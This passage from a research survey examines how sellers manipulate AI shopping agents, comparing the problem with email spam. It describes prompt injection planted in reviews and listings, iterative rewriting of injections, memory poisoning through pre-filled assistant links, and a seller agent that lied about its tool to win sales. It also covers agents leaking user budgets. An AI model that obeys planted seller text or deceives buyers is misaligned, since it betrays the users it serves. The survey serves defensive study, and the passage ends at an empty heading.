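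Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce their position bias. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and much less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained. The bias also persisted when the page was replaced with a plain text list of product data, a format closer to what an agent receives through a commerce protocol.

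Agents also made mistakes when one option was plainly best. When eight listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Larger rating differences led to far fewer errors. An honest seller with a slightly better product therefore cannot count on the agent choosing it, which gives that seller a reason to work on its wording too.

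Allouah and colleagues tested what rewriting a product description could achieve. They first measured how often a buyer agent chose each of eight products over 200 trials, then picked one product at random from those that had sold. They gave a seller agent the shop page, the product's features and all eight products' sales shares, and asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing anything. They then repeated the 200 trials. This is a small example of generative engine optimisation, which means writing content so that AI systems select or recommend it.

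The average gain in market share was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no measurable effect, but about a quarter made a large difference, including gains of 21.8 points for a mousepad sold to GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover sold to Gemini. The seller agent had only one attempt, so a seller who tested many rewrites and kept the successful ones, as spammers did with their word lists, would presumably do better than these averages. Only one seller was optimising, though, and its rivals might have cancelled some of the gain by doing the same.

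The price-equivalent audit also found that sellers can gain from careful wording. For GPT-4o, twelve truthful rewrites of one product description had price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%, though all contained the same facts and cues. The choice of cue made a larger difference. When the researchers tried nine cues on five pairs of headphones and kept the best one, that cue was worth 13.3 percentage points more in a fresh test than the average of the nine.

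### When seller agents make offers

The buyers in ACES read a page and never dealt with a seller. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market where buyer agents search for businesses, exchange messages with seller agents, receive offers and pay. They shop for customers who want things such as a restaurant meal or home repairs. The researchers measured consumer welfare as the value of what customers got minus what they paid.

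The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search tool found suitable businesses for them. They did much worse in larger markets, where finding a good match was harder. All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as offering something better. A seller can automate fast replies cheaply, so this bias rewards the sort of mass messaging that filled inboxes with spam. An agent's maker could presumably reduce the bias by having the agent collect several offers before comparing them.

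Some sellers in the simulation tried to manipulate buyers with false credentials, invented popularity or warnings about rivals. Others used prompt injection, text that an agent reads as an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected only by the strongest prompt injection. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers under prompt injection. The two smaller models also paid manipulative sellers more when those sellers only claimed authority or popularity. The order of models was similar in the audit, where Claude Sonnet was also less easily influenced than GPT-4o.

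### Results on newer models

Newer models still respond to badges and position. In a later poster on ACES, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same general pattern with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The models favoured different positions, and they chose a product less often if it had a sponsored tag and more often if the shop endorsed it.

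Other researchers have found much the same with different methods. The MIT Media Lab tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 experiments with ABxLab, its tool for altering the pages of an existing website. It concluded that order, ratings, prices and nudges largely determined what the agents chose. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tried eight common promotional tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. Scarcity and crossed-out "before" prices had mixed or negative effects. The price-equivalent audit and ACES also found that scarcity had little effect or made agents less likely to choose a product, so the scarcity result is fairly secure.

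Models from the same company can choose different products. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, Manic (2026) had three Claude models choose from the same 20 products 1,980 times, and they never agreed on the top product. A routine update can also shift demand. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row. A listing could lose sales after such an update even if neither the seller nor its rivals had changed anything.

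*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), published in Search Engine Journal in November 2026, describes the test that comes closest to measuring a spammer's success rate. Nine models made a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Only Claude Opus always avoided it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. Buying a fake deal is a mistake, whereas following a cue in the price-equivalent audit could be reasonable. The 37% depends heavily on which models were tested, so it isn't an estimate of how often shoppers' agents are fooled. Claude Opus's result is more informative because it shows that a current model can consistently avoid this fake deal.

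Buyer agents make some bad purchases for reasons unrelated to persuasion. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in a test by the payment company Visa, agents failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television or a laptop. The agents from Google and Meta did best. With error rates this high, an experiment on seller wording needs a comparison with neutral wording so that researchers don't mistake ordinary errors for the effects of persuasion.

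Agents may also be easier to persuade when they skip product details. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop where looking up those details carried an artificial cost. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* that agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they faced this cost and had only a vague instruction. An agent that skips the details has to rely on the title and first few lines of a listing, so a seller could put its best claim there and leave the package size for a later page.

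### Comparing the results with spam

The results support the earlier forecast that sellers can change an agent's choice with words that cost almost nothing. Vague praise and claims of scarcity have little effect on the choice, while specific claims about sales and relevant experts can have a large effect. If buyer agents come to place a large share of orders, low-stock warnings should become less common in listings and precise customer counts more common. This forecast would be wrong if low-stock warnings remained just as common in listings that only agents read.

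The effects of cues seem to add up, as word weights do in a naive Bayes filter. Buecheler and colleagues combined a sales claim, an expert endorsement and a scarcity claim in one listing for GPT-4o and found no sign that the cues strengthened or weakened one another. With only six pairs of products, they could have missed a moderate interaction. If the pattern holds, a seller can estimate the value of a combination by testing each cue separately, which takes far fewer tests. An agent's maker can do the same to check for weaknesses before release.

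The audit also lets us estimate in dollars what a seller, in the spammer's position, could gain from wording. A seller whose buyers use an agent like GPT-4o could add one sentence, charge up to about $17 more for $130 headphones, and still win half the sales against one competitor. Writing the sentence costs nothing if the seller doesn't mind lying and nobody checks. Changing "10,000" to "100,000" and calling the product number one raises the possible markup to about $28. An agent could therefore keep using sales figures safely only if someone other than the seller supplied or verified them.

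Differences between models give shoppers some protection, since a seller has to know which agent is reading before it can choose the best wording. Email users had similar protection because a word list that defeated one filter might fail against another. This protection is weaker when one agent dominates. A seller that tuned its listings to Muse alone would have reached about half of the agent orders on Forter's network in late November 2026. Updates to the model would sometimes make the seller's wording less effective, as retraining filters did with spammers' word lists. But Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on examples of the attacks, while an update to a general-purpose model may have nothing to do with shopping and could make the agent easier to persuade.

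## Whether persuasion makes an agent less loyal to its user

A seller's wording can change what a buyer agent chooses, but an agent that accepts a false claim may still be trying to serve its user. "Less loyal" can mean four things. The agent may obey an instruction a seller has planted in a page. It may keep its user's goal but misjudge which product serves it. It may drift from that goal over a long exchange, or because a seller has inserted something into its memory. Or sellers may shape the data the agent's maker uses to train the next version.

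Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give strong evidence that agents can be briefly misdirected, but they don't yet show that ordinary sales talk lastingly reduces an agent's loyalty to its user. The clearest way to cause a lasting effect is to plant a memory in the agent, which requires no persuasion.

### Obeying a seller's instruction

A naive Bayes filter cannot follow instructions in an email because it only counts words. A language model receives its user's request and the text of web pages in a single stream, and it cannot reliably treat the request as an instruction and the pages as information. In prompt injection, a seller, or anyone who can post a review, exploits this by adding text that the agent takes for an instruction.

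In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted text could manipulate AI browsing agents in a mock online shop. They planted text only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could write it, such as in reviews and product details. They tested two agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 1,872 runs with planted text. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Attacks on the user, such as causing an unwanted purchase or revealing personal details, succeeded about half the time, but the user's own task went noticeably wrong in only about 19% of runs, so someone who checked only that the shopping was done would often have missed the attack.

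Injected text worked best when it promoted the kind of product the user wanted, succeeding in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. When it promoted a product from another category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. Sellers mainly want to reach people who are already shopping for what they sell, so shopping agents are more vulnerable to the injections that sellers have the most reason to use.

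The researchers had written those injections and first tried them on other models. Injections on the live web are much less effective. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They tested seven models on a sample of these and some older injections. With the original wording, the injections achieved the attacker's goal on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. An attacking program then studied each failure and rewrote the injection, with up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

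Spammers who tested Lowd and Meek's filters needed thousands of messages to find good words, far more than the 64 attempts used here. But each rewritten injection was fitted to one page and one task, while a spammer's word list worked on many emails. A seller facing an agent that recommends products only needs to change the agent's answer, and injections with that goal succeeded much more often than those that required the agent to take an action. Against Sonnet 5, the rates were 41% and 8%.

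Some newer models resist injection much better. Anthropic says its largest agentic safety gains from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent seller could achieve.

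Persuasive wording can also make a model more likely to do what it is asked. Buecheler and colleagues summarise a test of 126,000 conversations with three leading models, in which prompts used seven classic principles of persuasion, including authority, social proof and scarcity. Partial or full compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The test used requests that the models' safety rules should make them resist, and it didn't involve shopping. The result may not apply to buyer agents, because scarcity increased compliance in the test but has little effect on which product an agent picks.

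A prompt injection normally stops influencing the agent when the session ends, unless it gets into the agent's memory. Its consequences, such as a purchase or a disclosed address, remain after the session.

The most direct defence is to keep instructions separate from data. In one design, a planning model sees the user's request but never reads a listing. A second model reads the listings but can only report facts back, not click or pay. However, the planner cannot respond to useful information it did not request, such as a note that the vacuum cleaner's filter is sold separately. The design also does not block false facts, because the second model reports them in the same way as true ones.

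Another defence is to screen each page for injections before the agent reads it, but like a spam filter, the screen can block harmless content. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose detector overall, but it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. At that rate, an agent comparing 30 honest listings would discard about four. A small detector trained for the job wrongly flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the page's format. The harmless pages were copies of attacked pages with the injection removed, so ordinary listings might be wrongly flagged less often.

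Screening has to be a separate step that can block the page. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same injection as an attack when separately asked to look for one.

### Misjudging which product serves the user

An agent can also ignore every planted instruction and still buy the wrong thing because it believed something false or gave a true claim too much weight. The price-equivalents in the previous section measure this kind of influence. The agent's goal hasn't changed, and it would choose well with better evidence.

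*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion makes an agent less loyal to its user in financial advice, shopping and general information. Each test case gave the model a user's needs, a set of options, some genuine evidence and some manipulated material, and the right answer was the option that the genuine evidence supported. Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly in 87.9% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.1%, while three small open models did so in 52% to 59%. The error rates of about 12% for Opus 4.8 and 16% for GPT-5.5 are upper limits on how often manipulation changed their decisions, because some of the errors were probably ordinary mistakes. In some of the financial cases, GPT-5.5 changed its advice in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, although it had information about how much ready cash the user needed.

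Prompting the models to reason about their users' interests did not help the strong ones. GPT-5.5's score slipped to 82.6% and Opus 4.8's to 87.4%, while one small model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 54% to 73%. The strong models were apparently already loyal to their users and needed better judgement about evidence.

Pictures can mislead an agent too. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues offered agents three pack sizes of the same soft drink and added false promotional claims to the photo of the least popular one. Its share of choices rose from 10% to 77%. When the page also showed a low rating for that pack, its share was 23%.

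One defence is for the agent to read structured fields, such as price, weight and star rating, instead of free text and pictures. A field that accepts only a number has no room for a sales pitch or an instruction. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents use such fields to check free text by pairing a malicious review, meant to make the agent cancel an order, with a star rating that either matched or contradicted it. With GPT-5, the contradictory rating cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 19%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with either rating. A real attacker would choose a matching rating, so fields protect the user only when someone other than the attacker fills them in. An agent that reads only fields also misses information that has no field, such as a customer's remark that a vacuum cleaner whistles on carpet.

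The agent can also check claims against outside sources. Sellers may respond by making false claims that are hard to verify. *Colosseum* (2026) studied AI agents that secretly colluded while working with others on a shared task, and concluded that successful persuasion relied on such claims. If sellers do the same, a buyer agent will have to give little weight to anything it can't check. That would hurt users who would have been happiest with a new product from a small maker, because nobody independent has tested it yet.

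Order effects have a simpler remedy. The agent can judge its shortlist several times in random order and keep the product that wins most often, much as Buecheler and colleagues balanced the order in their trials. This takes more computing time and discards the shop's own ranking, which may indicate what suits the search. The results can also mislead, because a model that always picks whichever of two products comes first will choose each half the time, just as if it rated them equally.

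### Giving way during a long exchange

In a negotiation, the other side can press the same point repeatedly and learn from each reply. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents 75 scenarios in which an agent represents one person while talking to another person whose interests may conflict with theirs. The other party probes, flatters and invents deadlines. In the used-car example, the seller's agent reveals the lowest price the seller would accept, then agrees to $500 less when the buyer threatens to leave.

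Li and Shi tested 13 models. Nine failed the person they represented in fewer than 20% of runs. Three failed in 54% to 75%, almost entirely because they refused that person's reasonable requests. The researchers also ran most of the models on new scenarios, where those from the group of nine revealed something they were meant to withhold in 18% of runs. Li and Shi tried a prompt with seven rules about loyalty, and separately trained smaller models to behave as if they had that prompt. Both methods reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. The researchers argue that this trade-off is a structural limit.

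A later result casts some doubt on that. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against another AI model that tried to work out its user's secrets from its replies. On Li and Shi's test, its leak rate fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%, while its refusal rate for legitimate requests fell from 41.7% to 11.1%. Both final rates were lower than those of the larger model Li and Shi had trained. So at least for small models, guarding a user's secrets needn't make a model less helpful.

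These tests show agents giving way under pressure, but they don't measure whether an agent's goal changes and stays changed. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured the effect of persuasion in a single scheduling negotiation. An agent told to persuade its counterpart got its preferred time slot in 36.3% of runs, compared with 2.7% without persuasion. Another 34.9% of runs ended with no deal, most often because the persuader turned down a compromise. Many of the persuaders also used manipulation, so honest argument alone can't explain the result.

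*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift because it examined the work agents did after being persuaded. In web research tasks, an AI judge rated persuaded agents' reports lower on several qualities that users care about. Persuasion can therefore affect more than the point under discussion, although doing worse research is different from starting to work for the persuader.

Researchers could test for drift directly by taking two copies of the same buyer agent and exposing one, with its memory switched on, to weeks of ordinary sales conversations. Both copies would then choose from the same products for the same user. If the exposed copy kept choosing worse products than the other, even from sellers it had never dealt with, that would be good evidence of a lasting loss of loyalty.

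Starting a fresh session for each seller, or at intervals in a long negotiation, should limit any drift. But the agent then forgets what sellers promised and which offers it has already turned down. It could carry over a short note of prices and terms, though anything carried over could include a seller's false claim.

### Revealing what the user would pay

An agent can weaken its user's bargaining position without being persuaded of anything. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer agent shop for wireless headphones by talking to a seller agent for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent had no budget but was given a description of its user, who might be described as a graduate student or a serious audiophile. In the other half, it had a budget in dollars and strict orders to keep it secret. A third AI agent then read each conversation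 and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

| Intended maximum price | Average estimate, user described in words | Average estimate, secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

For every extra $100 in the intended maximum, the estimate rose by about $100 when the agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. Alavi and Nozari attribute this to "role coherence". An agent that represents a careful student asks whether an upgrade is worth $40, while one that represents an audiophile asks about technical specifications and doesn't object to the price. When they removed every mention of the user's job, possessions and circumstances from the conversations, the estimates still rose by $93 for every extra $100.

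The agent was doing its job faithfully in these conversations, so telling it to be discreet would not solve the problem. Alavi and Nozari suggest that an intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request, the agent could vary the description from session to session, or many buyers could pool their requests so that no seller can link a conversation to one person. Each of these would make the shopping less personalized.

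The experiment has limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, and a model may be unusually good at reading conversations written by a copy of itself. The researchers also assigned a maximum price to each shopper description, so the estimates show what kind of shopper the agent was portraying, and a real graduate student might be willing to pay $300. The seller agent worked from a price list, could offer a discount of up to 10%, and was told to answer honestly, so it never used the information to charge more.

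Other studies have found more direct failures to protect a user's money. In rental negotiations, Huang and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 disclose a user's budget. Alavi and Nozari also cite 2025 negotiation experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which some buyer agents overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. Overspending doesn't necessarily mean an agent was persuaded, since a weak model can also overspend because it loses track of a limit or bargains badly.

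### Planting recommendations in memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations. If a seller can add a recommendation to the stored facts, the assistant may treat it as the user's preference in every later conversation. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

Companies are already trying to make users' AI assistants favour them. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Many were hidden behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with the company's text already in the input box. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. They could use free, ready-made software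 to build the buttons.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The attempts still have a lot in common with early spam, because sending the message costs almost nothing, the tools are easy to get, and lawful companies have joined in before any clear norm against it has formed.

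Keeping instructions apart from data does not stop this attack, because the planted text arrives through the input box and looks like a request from the user. Wang and colleagues also tested attack text added directly to the user's request, and it succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs. An assistant could reduce the danger by saving a memory from a pre-filled link only if the user confirms it.

A planted memory lasts until someone removes it. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, but a user has to suspect something before looking, and a line that calls a shop trustworthy may look harmless. Clearing the whole memory would also remove useful information, so the agent shopping for a quiet vacuum cleaner would forget that its user has a small flat and a dog. It might be better for the agent to record where each memory came from and ignore any that favour a seller when it compares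 products.

### Shaping the data used for training

Talking to a seller does not change the underlying model, but sellers can influence later versions. The model's maker can train those on web pages, past conversations and users' ratings, all of which sellers can influence. The poisoned spam filters described earlier were also trained on data that outsiders could influence.

Users' ratings may be the weakest point. Because users rarely see the offers their agent passed over, they may well be satisfied with a slightly worse product. If the agent's maker treats that satisfaction as a sign of good work, training will reinforce the choice. The seller doesn't need to plan this or even know about it.

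The evidence for this channel is indirect. It shows that training can change how loyal a model is, but not that sellers have done this. Huang and colleagues trained one small model for loyalty, which raised its share of correct decisions under manipulation from 52% to 80%. When they trained another on school mathematics alone, it became worse at protecting its user's information and at resisting manipulation. Li and Shi found that Qwen3-32B was among the nine models that did well, while Qwen3.5-27B, from the same family, refused too many of its user's requests. If training unrelated to sellers can shift loyalty this much, data that systematically rewards sellers' preferred choices might shift it too.

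An effect of this kind would reach every user of the new version and would last until the maker noticed and retrained the model. Makers can test each version on choices with a known best answer before releasing it. They can also leave conversations with sellers out of the training data, but the agent would then learn less about new products and how sellers behave. Whether a maker would want to correct a bias that earned it money depends on who controls the agent.

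### Limiting what a misled agent can spend

A spending limit works even if the agent notices nothing wrong, as long as the payment software enforces it and the agent cannot change it. Such a limit would stop an injected order for ten vacuum cleaners, but not most overpricing. In the price-equivalent audit, GPT-4o accepted a premium of about $28 on $130 headphones because of a best-seller claim, and a $160 limit would have allowed that purchase.

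An agent that knows the limit can also give information about it away. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, even a budget the agent was told to keep secret had some influence on the estimates. The user could store the limit only in the payment software, where the agent can't reveal it, but the agent might then spend time negotiating a deal it can't pay for. A strict limit also hides products that cost slightly more but would have suited the user much better.

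Asking the user to approve each purchase has a similar weakness. People will probably notice an absurd order, but the injections that succeeded most often promoted the kind of product the user had asked for. The losses that get past both safeguards are therefore likely to be small and frequent, such as paying $20 more for a decent vacuum cleaner because the user never saw an equally quiet one that costs less.

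## What happens when every seller optimises its claims

In most of the experiments described so far, one seller changed its wording while its rivals left theirs alone. In a real market the rivals would respond. If every seller adds the phrases that persuade buyer agents, buyers may no longer learn anything from them, and sellers with good products lose too.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described an extreme version of this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are "lemons", which have defects that buyers discover only after the sale. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Buyers who can't tell the two apart will pay at most the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers then realise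 that only lemons are left and offer no more than $4,000. The good cars go unsold, although each is worth $2,000 more to a buyer than to its owner.

Owners of good cars could say their cars are good, but owners of lemons would say the same. Economists call a claim that costs nothing and that nobody can check "cheap talk". If such a claim raised the price, every seller would make it, so buyers learn nothing from hearing it. But if buyers can verify claims, sellers of good cars will prove their quality, and buyers can assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. And if a false claim costs the seller more than a true one, as with a money-back guarantee, making the claim is some evidence that it is true.

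If nobody checks listings, the theory of cheap talk predicts that seller agents will make whatever claims get their products selected, and that buyer agents will have no reliable basis for choosing between products.

### A market where the truth was known

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real products whose quality the researchers had measured. The products were data tools, programs that an AI agent can call to fetch information from Amazon or Instagram. For each platform, the researchers took ten popular tools from an online store. They also chose 30 targets (Amazon products or Instagram accounts) and 12 fields, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. Asking for each field of each target gave 360 questions per platform.

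Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on every target to find out which questions it could answer. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of them, and four Amazon tools answered none. One of the four was a database of sellers' contact details, which had come up in the store's search results for "amazon". A buyer choosing at random would get an answer 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram. A buyer that always chose a suitable tool would get one 98% of the time on Amazon and 94% on Instagram.

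The buyer agents ran on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer read ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters, in random order, and chose one tool. Each tool had its own seller agent, which saw the tool's original description, its input format and one real record of its output. The seller also saw all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. It could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model. There were 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two buyer models and two platforms.

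Tang and colleagues counted two kinds of inflated claim. If *K* is the set of fields that a description claims, *E* the set of fields in the record that the seller agent saw, and *D* the set of fields that the tool returns for at least half of the targets, then

unsupported claims = the number of fields in *K* but not in *E*,

overclaimed fields = the number of fields in *K* but not in *D*.

Suppose a seller agent claims that its tool returns a price, a sales rank and a stock level. The agent's record shows a price and a rank, but the tool returns a rank for only 10 of the 30 products and never returns a stock level. The rank and the stock level are both overclaimed, but only the stock level is unsupported. Overclaimed fields measure accuracy regardless of what the seller agent knew, while unsupported claims measure honesty because the agent had the contrary evidence.

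### Inflated claims and buyers' choices

Descriptions ended up claiming more fields in all 20 markets, which is why the researchers call the process "toolflation". The vendors' own Amazon descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaimed fields. That rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the seller models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models differed more in honesty. In the final round, Gemini 3.8 Flash's descriptions averaged 4.7 unsupported claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while the other four models averaged at most 0.8. The vendors' Amazon descriptions started at 0.5, so those four models added few claims that their evidence contradicted, but they didn't remove the existing ones.

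The table shows results before any rewriting and over the last five rounds. Success is the share of questions that the chosen tool could answer. A range gives the results for the two buyer agents.

| Author of the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyers' success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
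| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

Under the first four models, optimisation often helped buyers. Their success ended higher than it started in 11 of 16 markets, because descriptions that named specific fields made it easier to pick the right tool for a question. But the vendor with the best tool lost at least ten percentage points of share in five of the eight combinations of platform and model, as buyers moved to other capable tools.

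Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied whichever descriptions were winning. In one Amazon round, six of the ten descriptions opened with the same sentence. Buyer agents then chose the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 10% if position didn't matter. The order was random, so this was close to choosing at random, and on Amazon the success rate fell almost to the 28% that random choice would give. Tools that could answer fewer than one question in ten received between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices.

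In one of these markets, the database of seller contacts sold only when its seller agent lied about what it was. At first the agent described it roughly accurately, and no buyer chose it. From round four the agent presented it as a tool for fetching product data, with an opening sentence and a list of fields copied from its rivals, and buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. Twice the agent went back to describing a contact database, and both times sales stopped until it copied its rivals again. With the same buyer agent and any of the other four seller models, the tool ended the run with no sales and a description of a seller database, such as Claude Opus 5's, which began "SELLERS/SUPPLIERS, not products".

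Other evidence supports the fallback to list position. In Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose between pairs of tools. When the two descriptions were identical, the models chose the first about 86% of the time. Order made no difference to the smaller model when one tool plainly didn't cover the request, for instance because it served the wrong region. A checkable specification helped a tool about as much as one superlative such as "world-class", so an honest seller gained nothing extra from being precise. Praise did better here than in the price-equivalent audit, probably because Wang's tools had no prices for the models to weigh against it.

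### How far the result applies

Tang and colleagues removed nearly all the other information a buyer could use. All tools cost the same, and buyers saw no vendor names, ratings or sales figures. Each question began a new session, so buyer agents couldn't remember which tools had failed them. With memory or ratings, buyers would probably have dropped the useless tools within a few rounds, so the fall to near-random choice is a worst case. Equal prices also ruled out Akerlof's spiral, because good vendors could neither raise their prices nor leave. The effect of the 300-character limit is harder to judge, because it left less room both for false claims and for details that a rival couldn't plausibly copy.

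The poor results with Gemini 3.8 Flash also depended on its instructions. In shorter reruns on Amazon, adding a sentence telling sellers to claim only what their tools returned raised buyers' success from 41% to 94%. Telling sellers instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected lowered it from 41% to 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave about the same results with all three instructions.

The store could also make the claims verifiable. It runs the tools itself, so it could follow each vendor's description with a list of the fields the tool has actually returned. A shop that sells vacuum cleaners has no such record of their noise levels and would have to pay someone to measure them.

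### When every seller attacks

The buyer agents in this market always chose a tool, so total sales were the same whatever the sellers wrote. If an agent can decline to recommend anything, sellers can also lose as a group. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) studies preference manipulation attacks, in which a seller writes text designed to make an AI system favour its product. Some are prompt injections, while others are only exaggerated claims. When Microsoft's Bing Copilot had to choose between an invented camera and real ones from brands such as Nikon, hidden text raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34% to 59%.

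The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many of them attacked. A seller gained by attacking no matter how many of its rivals already were. But when all four attacked, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running in the search engine Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts that way. The invented figures below show a seller's chance of being recommended when it has one rival.

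| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller refrains | 50% | 20% |
| Seller attacks | 70% | 35% |

Each seller does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if both attack, each has a 35% chance of being recommended, instead of the 50% chance each has if neither attacks, and the assistant recommends neither seller 30% of the time.

Sellers meet repeatedly, so fear of retaliation might hold them back. Suppose each refrains until the other attacks, and from then on always attacks. Let *δ* be the weight a seller gives to the next period's sales relative to this period's. Refraining for good is worth 50 ÷ (1 − *δ*). Attacking now is worth 70 + 35*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Refraining is therefore at least as good when

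*δ* ≥ (70 − 50) ÷ (70 − 35) ≈ 0.57.

An established shop would easily meet this condition, but a seller that plans to disappear next week would not.

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, analysed a repeated game of this kind in which attacks succeed only some of the time. Sellers can sustain restraint more easily when attacks are expensive and they care about the future. But under some conditions, making attacks less likely to succeed encourages them. A partial defence reduces the gain from attacking alone, but it also reduces the damage when everyone attacks, so sellers have less to fear from retaliation. In the example, suppose a defence lowers the lone attacker's chance from 70% to 65% and raises each seller's chance when both attack from 35% to 45%. The required *δ* rises to 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, and some sellers who used to refrain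 will now attack. Hu's basic model also assumes that sellers can see each other's attacks, which makes restraint easier, but hidden text on a rival's page is hard to spot.

Later experiments tested ordinary rewriting instead of attacks. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto and colleagues found that early adopters gained a lot, but the gains shrank towards zero as more sellers used the same method. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) reports that when 80% of competing pages had been optimised, a page rewritten with any single technique was less visible than an untouched page had been when nobody optimised. Untouched pages also lost visibility, so sellers couldn't avoid the loss by choosing not to optimise.

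These results make tests in which only one seller optimises, such as the rewriting test in ACES, less useful. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, concludes that such tests cannot predict what happens at equilibrium. It recommends testing each method with different proportions of sellers using it, from none to all. It also notes that the attack experiments of 2024 do not establish what equilibrium the open web will reach.

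Etsy, a large marketplace for independent sellers, has adapted to AI readers without an obvious collapse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Ethayarajh and Frey, 2026) measured how much the text of Etsy listings helps predict an AI model's choices. This "machine-usable information" rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. According to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, the study covered more than six million listings and found no significant loss of information for human readers. But the measure doesn't test whether listings are true, so a false claim that reliably persuaded agents would raise it too.

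### The cost to lawful senders and honest sellers

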